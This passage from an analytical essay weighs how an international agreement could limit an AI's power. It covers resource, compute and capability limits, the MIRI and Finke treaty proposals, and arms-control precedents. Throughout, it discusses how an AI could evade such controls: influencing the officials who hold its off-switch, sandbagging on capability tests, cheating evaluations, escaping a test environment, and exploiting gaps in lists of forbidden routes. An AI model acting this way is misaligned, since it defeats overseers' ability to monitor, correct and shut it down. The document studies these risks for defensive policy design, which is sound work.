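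One of his arguments against the theorems replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. By that reasoning, developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd because a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

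Thorstad adds that swapping an agent's rewards shows how a different agent would behave. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, no matter how many rearrangements of those numbers would lead it to do something else. One could reply that slightly different training might have produced one of those rearrangements, but he doubts that anyone can easily tell whether this is true.

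Tarsney was responding to an earlier version of these criticisms, which Thorstad (2024) set out as five challenges in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney agrees that the theorems rest on narrow assumptions, and offers his own results as more general. He does not claim that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random, or that developers will find it hard to give AIs good goals.

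These doubts weaken the case for limiting an AI's resources less than they weaken a forecast of takeover. A bank limits how much a clerk can withdraw even though it doesn't believe that most clerks are thieves. If the AI has scruples like Thorstad's, the governments may lose some useful work by limiting its resources, but they will be no less safe.

Dreamland does count against using POWER as the gauge. With the random rewards used earlier, an AI trapped among 99 harmless states, able to move between them or stay in any one, would score 0.99, higher than the 0.9 for an AI with nine ways of running a country's hospitals. The governments would have to weight the states by how much control each gives over human affairs, much as they would have to weight hospital arrangements when measuring their own options.

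### The state of vulnerability

If the governments set a separate limit for each resource instead of using a single number, the AI could stay at 90% of every limit and set off no alarm, even if the combination was enough for entrenchment. But a single number would require a rate for converting computing power into cooperation, and there is no obvious one. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about subtracting human control from AI capability, since neither has an agreed measure on a single scale.

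A report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research offers policymakers a standard for judging an AI's resources and powers together. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which an advanced AI has, or could independently acquire, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once something triggers it. They compare this state to a wired bomb that needs only a spark. An affordance is an opportunity to affect the world, such as a connection to the freight network, and a permission is an authorisation to use it. The trigger may be misalignment, where the AI's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction.

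This standard does not require the AI to want power, because a malfunction can trigger the harm, so Gallow's and Thorstad's objections hardly affect it. It covers both what the AI holds and what it could obtain. An AI with an empty bank account and the skill to break into any bank would count as a danger, even though it would be within a limit on its balance.

Stix and colleagues describe two ways of reaching this state. An AI may get around its restrictions and take what it needs, or people may hand over access because they misjudge the system or fear falling behind competitors. In the running example, the governments gave the AI its role in hospitals and freight for good reasons.

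The negotiators might therefore be in a state of vulnerability on the day they sign. That depends on what a superintelligence could acquire, which they cannot measure directly. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when society will cross the threshold. They advise people to avoid crossing it and, if that fails, to keep the danger suspended through monitoring, testing and emergency plans. They also say that people in this state of suspension may not know why nothing has happened yet, and that any change in the AI's abilities or access could end the suspension. Their report does not cover human disempowerment, so it gives the negotiators little help with gradual dependence like that of the hospitals.

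Its practical advice applies to an agreement better than its definition does. Before granting a permission, officials should ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. For example, an AI that plans deliveries does not need authority to sign freight contracts. If the governments had kept that authority, they could have questioned the contracts before food and medicine came to depend on them. The governments would need to repeat the assessment whenever the AI's abilities or access changed, because a permission that is harmless today may not be harmless for a more capable system.

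### Influence over the people who hold the resources

Tarsney gives an example of power gained without resources. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that the group would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, though none has any more money than before. Ministers who deferred to the AI in the same way would give it power over budgets, power stations and armies that still belonged to the government. Its set of available lotteries would grow enormously without any measured gain in its resources.

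Clark explains why this route may appeal even to an AI that values human welfare. Such an AI has a strong reason not to harm the population, but only a few people hold the power to override it. Suppose 20 officials control the switch in a country of 50 million. If the AI adds up everybody's welfare, harming those 20 barely changes the total, and it may be able to influence them without harming them at all.

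Clark calculates that the harm to those officials would deter the AI only if the share of the population holding the override is at least as large as the share of its goal that the AI would secure by capturing them. If capturing them would secure an extra 1% of the goal, 500,000 people would have to hold the override. The calculation assumes that the harm falls only on the captured officials and that the AI sees no value in being corrected. Clark also sets the ratio between the AI's best attainable result and the population's total welfare to one, without evidence. An AI that expected humans to catch its mistakes would have a better reason to leave the officials alone, and this reason would be just as strong if only 20 people held the override.

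Influencing 20 officials would take very little computing power. Talking with each of them for an hour a day would use a tiny fraction of what the AI's medical work uses, and the conversations would look like the advice that the governments asked it to give.

The governments could respond by counting a resource as the AI's if the person who controls it nearly always follows the AI's advice. If 15 of the 20 officials had accepted every recommendation for two years, inspectors would count the switch as the AI's. But inspectors could not tell from that record whether the officials had checked each recommendation and found it sound or had stopped checking.

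Human experts could test whether an official still checks the AI's recommendations by occasionally slipping in a flawed one. If a careful official has a 70% chance of noticing each flaw, the chance of missing five in a row is about 0.2% (0.3^5), so anyone who missed all five has very probably stopped checking. This test would reveal laziness and habit, but it would miss an official who still checks everything after the AI has gradually changed their idea of a good outcome.

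## Judging a breach by gains in capability

An AI would need very little money or electricity to gradually change what 20 officials want, but it would need skill at changing minds. Other routes that resource meters would miss also depend on ability. The negotiators could record what the AI can do on the day of signing and treat any unapproved increase in its abilities as a breach, even if the AI has not yet used them. Even if the list of thresholds has gaps, an AI cannot take a route it isn't capable of finding.

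Limiting an AI's capability would reduce the risk but not remove it. If there were ten unlisted routes and a weak AI had a 1% chance of finding each one in any year, its chance of finding at least one would be about 10% in the first year but 63% over ten years (1 − 0.99^100). The hospital route requires no gain in capability, because it depends on people losing their skills.

Governments can measure capability directly, by testing the AI, or infer it from inputs such as the computing power used in training. They can count inputs before a system exists, which makes inputs attractive to anyone who wants to stop a dangerous system from being built.

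### A drafted agreement that limits inputs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building a superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their draft agreement has fifteen articles.

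The main limits cap the number of floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, used in training. The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations, which is below the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025. A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, further training may not exceed 10^23 operations.

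Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so hiding one would be a poor way to break the ban. At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work. Countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and accept up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year.

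The draft also restricts research, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The restrictions cover general training methods, more efficient chips, and ways of training a model across scattered sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and might work inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers between them.

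They would have preferred to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. For the same reason, they want governments to act before a superintelligence exists. Once a system is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new systems, which requires more invasive checks. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build a superintelligence. Negotiators could borrow that presumption for a capability standard, so that they would not have to prove the AI's purpose in gaining a new ability.

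In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when such limits should end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveys set out conditions for ending the treaty entirely. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but is unrelated to whether AI has become safe, while progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to judge. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

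A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members need time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing country must first give up or disable its large clusters.

### What changes when the AI is a party

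Both proposals bind states and, through them, developers, but not an AI, and MIRI's draft is meant to prevent superintelligence from existing at all. In the running example, the AI is already operating in three data centres. A ban on large training runs would not reduce the abilities it already has, and if those were enough for entrenchment on the day of signing, a ban on further gains would come too late. The negotiators would have to regulate every later change to the system, including extra training, new tools and any successor it builds.

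Inspectors would lose some of their best sources. A government that trains a forbidden model in secret needs engineers, and one of them may tell inspectors. An AI that used spare time on the drug research computers to improve itself would employ nobody whom inspectors could interview. Governments would find it easier to watch three known buildings than to search the world for chips, but they would lose that advantage if a copy of the AI escaped.

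The exit terms also work poorly for an agreement with an AI. A country that leaves MIRI's agreement still faces sanctions or force from the remaining members, but an AI that no longer had to accept human control might face nothing comparable. Finke also warns that companies with money at stake would try to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, regardless of what the condition was meant to achieve. An AI that wanted more freedom would have the same reason to do this and would probably be better at it.

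Scher and Thiergart consider it "likely futile" to design technical checks now that would withstand a superintelligence, which might, for example, discover a way to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors monitor. Their warning is about verification between states in a world that contains such a system, but it seems at least as serious when the system itself is being inspected.

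### What a fixed compute limit comes to permit

Even between states, a fixed limit on operations becomes looser as training methods improve. If the operations needed for a given capability fall k-fold each year, then after t years a limit of L permits what would have taken

L × k^t

operations at signing. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a 3-fold fall each year. The table compares this with a 10-fold fall, which is only a supposition, for a limit of 10^24. The last row assumes that the 16 chips keep the same speed.

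| | At signing | After two years, 3-fold fall | After two years, 10-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit permits, in operations at signing | 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Operations needed to match a model that took 10^24 at signing | 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 |
| Time that 16 H100s need to match it | 2 years | 81 days | 7 days |

With the 10-fold annual fall, within two years anyone could match that model without asking permission, using a cluster too small to need declaring and a week of computing. With the 3-fold annual fall, this would become possible after a little over four years. Over Finke's five-year term, the 3-fold fall would mean that a fixed limit permitted what once took 243 times as many operations. Finke acknowledges that a limit on computing power will not by itself stop AI from improving.

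A rate close to 10-fold is plausible if AI speeds up the research, since doubling the pace of progress would turn a 3-fold yearly fall into a 9-fold one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a November 2026 report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to AI research. The estimate is of overall capability, which extra computing power also raises, so it does not show that training methods alone are improving twice as fast.

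Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. They worry about such jumps because they may come with little warning. A government that reviewed its limits once a year might find that a limit had been too high for eleven months.

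MIRI's draft deals with this by restricting research and by making the limits adjustable. The head of its technical body could lower a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it there. But the body would need to know how far to lower it. If the number of operations needed for a given capability fell 10-fold each year and the body only divided the limit by 3, the limit would be about 11 times too high after two years. Limiting operations therefore still requires measuring capability directly, and the draft lets the body test models from declared training runs to see how much capability a given number of operations now provides.

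Some training may also go uncounted. A run on 100,000 H100s is easy to find if the chips are all in one place, but Scher and Thiergart expect that developers could split it among, say, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They consider this too little to reliably reveal a secret data centre, so they prefer to track chips from the factory.

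### Gains that need no training run

An AI can also improve without any training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles that tests how efficiently an AI learns to act in unfamiliar environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the test's organisers provide and 99.9% with a more specialised layer of software around it. The difference might be smaller in open-ended work, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, but counting training operations would not detect it.

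Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods (better ways to instruct a model) that make an old AI much more capable. They also want the research ban to cover better algorithms for running models.

In the running example, the governments might make the AI more capable themselves, by giving it more chips so that it can spend longer on each diagnosis, or by letting it keep records from one case to the next. A limit on running time and chips would catch some of these gains, much as a resource standard would. But the AI might also write itself two pages of advice on a certain kind of problem, and its later work might improve with no visible change in its electricity use. A rule requiring approval for gains in capability would have to cover software, memory and notes as well as training.

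### Testing the AI directly

A good test would detect a gain in capability whatever its source. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A government could set an alarm level of, say, 48 hours and treat any higher reading as a breach.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could not say whether that alarm should go off. Its standard method, which counts attempts to cheat as failures, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust, and turned to the long-term trend and to other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference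 of about 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

There is a case for using the highest figure in an agreement with an AI. A developer that wants to know whether a model can do honest engineering should count cheating as failure, but negotiators worry about an AI that gets what it wants by getting around rules, so a successful cheat is evidence of an ability that matters to them. However, METR says estimates as high as 270 hours are far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

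Tests of AI capability include few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more. If a model solved about half of those 31, and the results were independent, the margin of error on its success rate would be about 18 percentage points either way. A month later, METR (2026) described even the larger collection as "now nearly saturated". In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A test for a superintelligence might need tasks that take people years, and people who could tell whether the AI had done them properly.

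Testing also adds to D, the time to detection. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the organization has limited capacity, so it may not measure a model until some time after release, or may skip it. Companies also keep stronger models in-house, and Mowshowitz argues that the recent acceleration becomes clear only when the data include them. Governments would therefore need the right to test the system that is actually running and to retest it after every change.

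Benchmarks can also exaggerate gains in capability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. Using OpenAI's figures on its own work, Naam finds that from June to October 2026, the length of task its AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If he is right, an alarm based on benchmarks might go off too early, which would have drawbacks but would be less dangerous than going off too late.

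Naam's argument concerns models whose developers want high scores, whereas an AI that risks being switched off for improving would have reason to score low. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, already lists sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) among the concerns about OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A low score would therefore be little evidence that the AI had stayed within its limit, although a genuine high score would prove that it had not. Finke prefers limits on computing power for a similar reason, since nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that withstands deliberate attempts to get around the definition.

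### Narrow gains and overall scores

Even if the AI did its best on every test, the governments would still have to decide which abilities to test and how to combine the results. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) argues that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and there is no correct way to weight the many possible goals and environments. Two equally plausible formulas could therefore give the same system very different scores.

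They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, sometimes within the same field. Mowshowitz similarly describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166 overall on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering were six points apart, three times its overall lead, and Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering with 167.

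An AI that improves unevenly could gain a dangerous ability without raising its overall score much. Suppose the governments test 20 skills, score each out of 100, and set the alarm at a 5-point rise in the average. If only the AI's score for influencing legislators changes, from 40 to 90, the average rises by 2.5 points and the alarm doesn't go off. Lowering the threshold to 2 points would catch this gain, but the alarm would also go off if the AI became 3 points better at everything.

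A single score would catch most gains in capability if an AI's abilities usually improved together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that human scores on intelligence tests may go along with some broader set of abilities, but they see no reason to assume the same pattern in a system with a different structure and history. An AI that could choose what to improve might also break the pattern deliberately by working only on skills that count for little in the average.

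The governments could instead set a separate alarm for each skill. A 10-point limit on every skill would catch the gain in influencing legislators at once, but only because somebody had included that skill among the 20. An untested skill leaves the same kind of gap as an unlisted route. A list of skills may still be easier to complete than a list of routes, since persuasion, planning and programming would each help with many routes.

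Medical skill is the hardest case because the governments hired the AI for it and will want it to improve. They would probably approve each gain in diagnosis or treatment, so none would count as a breach. But each gain would give hospitals another reason to stop training doctors to work without the AI.

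## How often capable searchers find routes nobody listed

A gap in a list matters only if the AI finds it. People who distrust lists expect a capable searcher to find gaps routinely, while people who defend lists expect most of what it finds to look familiar. For decades, engineers have let programs search for solutions, so the negotiators can look at what those programs produced. The surprising solutions fall into the same three grades as routes to entrenchment: overlooked ones, long ones that experts could follow but not find, and opaque ones that experts could not understand.

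### Evolved circuits and simulated creatures

Paul Layzell wanted a computer to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but he wanted a design without one. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes how he connected ten transistors to a board of programmable switches. A program tried different wirings and combined the best-scoring ones into new wirings. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Transistors are extremely unlikely to start oscillating by chance, so Layzell also gave credit for any strong output, even noise.

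Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had apparently picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them, using the copper tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. The signals stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second of each measurement, long enough to earn a good score. Layzell had supplied transistors as the working parts, but the search also used the board they were plugged into.

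The radio was an overlooked route, because electronics engineers understand aerials well. The circuits that did oscillate were harder to explain. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the circuit did not oscillate, and Bird and Layzell could not say exactly how the real one worked. These oscillators come closer to an opaque route than anything else in the early evidence, although what was unexplained was how one particular board behaved, rather than any law of physics. They also did what Layzell had asked, so a check on results alone would have passed them.

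*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 stories of this kind from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, a team wanted a six-legged robot to cope with broken legs, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk if no foot ever touched the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team had plainly overlooked this route, since they understood it as soon as they watched the video.

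A program evolved to play the Atari game Q\*bert found a bug that took a long series of ordinary moves to trigger. After the program completed the first level in a particular sequence, the platforms blinked, the next level never started, and points accumulated rapidly. The best score by a program rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Decades of human play had not revealed the bug, and even the game's original developers, who had written a different version, did not know about it.

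The story most relevant to an agreement concerns Charles Ofria, who studied small programs that copy themselves with random errors. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent. The programs got past two versions of the test without any intelligence or wish to deceive.

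None of this shows how often such surprises happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes and chose the best of 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. Other biases make surprises seem less common. Researchers usually fix a loophole and publish only the final experiment, so many surprises never reach print. Readers who already know the answer also tend to overestimate how easily they would have predicted it. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do but still sometimes get comical results from a new simulation.

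### Go and chess

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. A Go board has 361 points, so a complete list of possible moves would have included this one, but the experts misjudged where it would lead. That makes it a long route, like a dangerous combination of permitted actions.

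DeepMind's AlphaZero provides the best evidence on the other side. It learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and strong players can follow most of its moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether human chess concepts, such as king safety, could be read from the activity inside its network. Many could, though usually only in part. Early in training, the network's evaluations depended mostly on which side had more pieces, and concepts such as king safety and mobility became important only later. However, the method detects correlations, so it does not prove that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves.

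Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that appeared in its own games but not in human ones, and turned them into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue the attack, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying examples, the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves than before.

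This favours long routes over opaque ones, because the grandmasters could learn ideas that centuries of chess had not produced. But Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to another program, so the grandmasters may never have seen the strangest ones. The experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't show how many are beyond them. The grandmasters also learned from AlphaZero's solutions. If people first see an AI's solution when the AI carries it out, they may understand it too late for that to help them.

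### From closed games to the open world

Chess is a poor guide to how often a searcher will step outside the situation its designers had in mind, because no legal move does so. Bird and Layzell similarly point out that a simulated device can respond only to the influences a programmer has included, whereas a real circuit can respond to anything in the room. Their search was much simpler than AlphaZero's, but it found a radio because it ran in a real laboratory. The openness of the setting may therefore matter as much as the searcher's ability.

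In another respect, games make search look more powerful than it would be elsewhere. AlphaZero could play millions of practice games and learn from every loss, but an AI cannot practise taking control of a health service millions of times. It would have to rely on a simulation, and a plan that succeeds in a simulation may fail outside it. For example, a calculation error in one program let simulated swimmers in Lehman and colleagues' collection reach physically impossible speeds by twitching.

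Modern AI systems sometimes leave the environment their developers prepared. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before, during a test that was not meant to involve the company.

### The mathematics of 2026

Although its rules are fixed, mathematics is more open than chess because nobody can search everything that follows from them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems. According to The Week's *Proof*, the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers" at the time.

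In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 copies of the model, working together, proved in 88 hours that the equations can break down in this way. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

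Until recently, experts had not expected this answer. The mathematician Diego Córdoba says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that ten years earlier "nobody believed there was a singularity" (the technical name for such a breakdown). But the proof relied heavily on a human strategy, which Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed and few others were pursuing.

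A month later OpenAI published results that suggest a rough success rate. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The model therefore produced about one family of results for every eleven problems it attempted.

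If the AI in the running example had the same 9% chance of finding each of ten unlisted routes, and the chances were independent, it would find at least one about 61% of the time (1 − 0.91^10). The earlier calculation gave 97% because it assumed a 30% chance for each route. The comparison is only an illustration, because OpenAI chose the problems, some of the results are partial, and mathematicians had already stated each problem clearly, whereas nobody has stated the unlisted routes. But the average result took only about as much computing power as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, so a system with years to search could try far more than ten ideas.

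### Whether experts could follow the proofs

Mathematicians have struggled to understand many of these results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the AI companies' papers as almost impenetrable to humans. It also reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code meant to confirm it. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but not the one in the paper.

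In November a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof of part of another prize problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The committee had checked that the statement proved by the Lean code matched the problem, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes it as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

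The number theorist Dongryul Kim found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven problems, removed some technical difficulties from his work. But he told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

The longest proof came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to finish it. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof. Hindustan Times'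 *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge admitted his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

These proofs are unusually pure examples of long routes, because every step follows from rules that people wrote. People also did much of the groundwork. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London described the Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. The particle physics proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten said that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. Mathematicians may also catch up quickly. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that a human proof was emerging.

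For anyone who must act within weeks, though, a route that takes years to understand is no better than an opaque one. Mathematicians can accept a proof before they understand it because Lean checks the logic. The negotiators have no equivalent for a plan to reorganise hospitals, because nobody can yet write "humans will still be able to replace the AI" as a statement that a computer could prove. Even in mathematics, people must confirm that the statement in the code is the one they wanted proved.

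In October OpenAI said that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers had long assumed that the hypothesis was true because nobody had found a way around it, whereas the rule that chemistry cannot turn lead into gold rests on a tested physical law. If the disproof holds up, negotiators should be wary of leaving a route off their list merely because experts believe it is impossible.

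### Surprise and irreversible gains

None of these machine searches produced a gain that people could not undo. Layzell could rewire his board, Ofria could change his test, and a proof takes nothing from anyone. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. This record is only mildly reassuring, because the circuits, game players and theorem provers controlled nothing that could have entrenched them. Researchers could also patch each loophole and start again, which humans could not do once an AI was entrenched.

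Negotiators can use the record to judge what kind of surprise to prepare for. Overlooked routes turn up even in very simple searches, and long routes are common when a strong searcher works in a domain with exact rules. There is little evidence for opaque routes, and no machine has yet puzzled modern experts in the way an air conditioner would have puzzled people in the 11th century. This doesn't make lists much more reliable, since one overlooked route is enough to make a list fail, but it does suggest that people could recognise many routes if somebody pointed them out in time.

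Lasting gains from surprise are easier to find in the history of conquest. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca town of Cajamarca with fewer than 200 men. The Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war, had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby and agreed to meet him. The Spaniards seized him at the meeting, collected a huge ransom and killed him anyway. Anyone comparing the sizes of the two forces would have seen no danger to Atahualpa. The decisive step was an overlooked route, because the Incas already knew about ambushes and hostage-taking, even though horses and guns were new to them. Disease was closer to an opaque route, since neither side knew what caused it, but the Spaniards did not plan its spread.

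The East India Company's rise resembles an agreement more closely. In 1765, after losing a battle to the Company, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The tax revenue helped the trading firm pay for an army and eventually rule much of India. Like the AI in the hospitals, the Company gained much of its power through arrangements the other side had formally accepted.

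These cases have serious limits as evidence about a superintelligence. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Incas. They had ships, steel, some immunity to the diseases they carried, and many local allies, so their success shows what technology and politics can do but gives little evidence about better search. A superintelligence might have a larger advantage than the Spaniards did, or it might lack the allies and weapons that made their advantage effective. The Incas also had no switch that could disable the Spaniards.

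Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. From 1641 Japan confined Dutch traders to a small island at Nagasaki under rules similar to a list of permitted actions, and the arrangement lasted two centuries. It broke down after American warships arrived in 1853, a threat from a party that the rules did not bind.

Even successful conquerors did not always keep power permanently. British rule in India ended in 1947, 182 years after the British gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, partly because it depended on Indians' cooperation and British voters' willingness to pay for it. An AI that could run its own factories and power stations would not need that kind of cooperation or funding from people.

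## What arms control shows about lists and general prohibitions

Even simple searches find routes that nobody listed, so negotiators may want a general prohibition to cover whatever their list leaves out. Governments have tried this with weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with lists, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a clause for technology that did not yet exist, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited how quickly Iran could make the material for a bomb.

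### A general ban with lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by naming chemicals. Article II, in the text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty), covers every toxic chemical "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". To be exempt, a chemical's type and quantity must also fit the permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals through its action on life processes.

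Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. A water company may store tonnes of chlorine, which is not on any of the treaty's lists, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army stores it to use against people. The rule does not need updating when somebody invents a new poison.

The treaty also has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers those that industry uses in smaller amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it uses in larger amounts. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The schedules determine what members must declare and most of what inspectors routinely check. Inspectors also visit some large plants that make unlisted chemicals, but only above thresholds measured in tonnes, whereas an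 assassin needs far less than a gram of a nerve agent.

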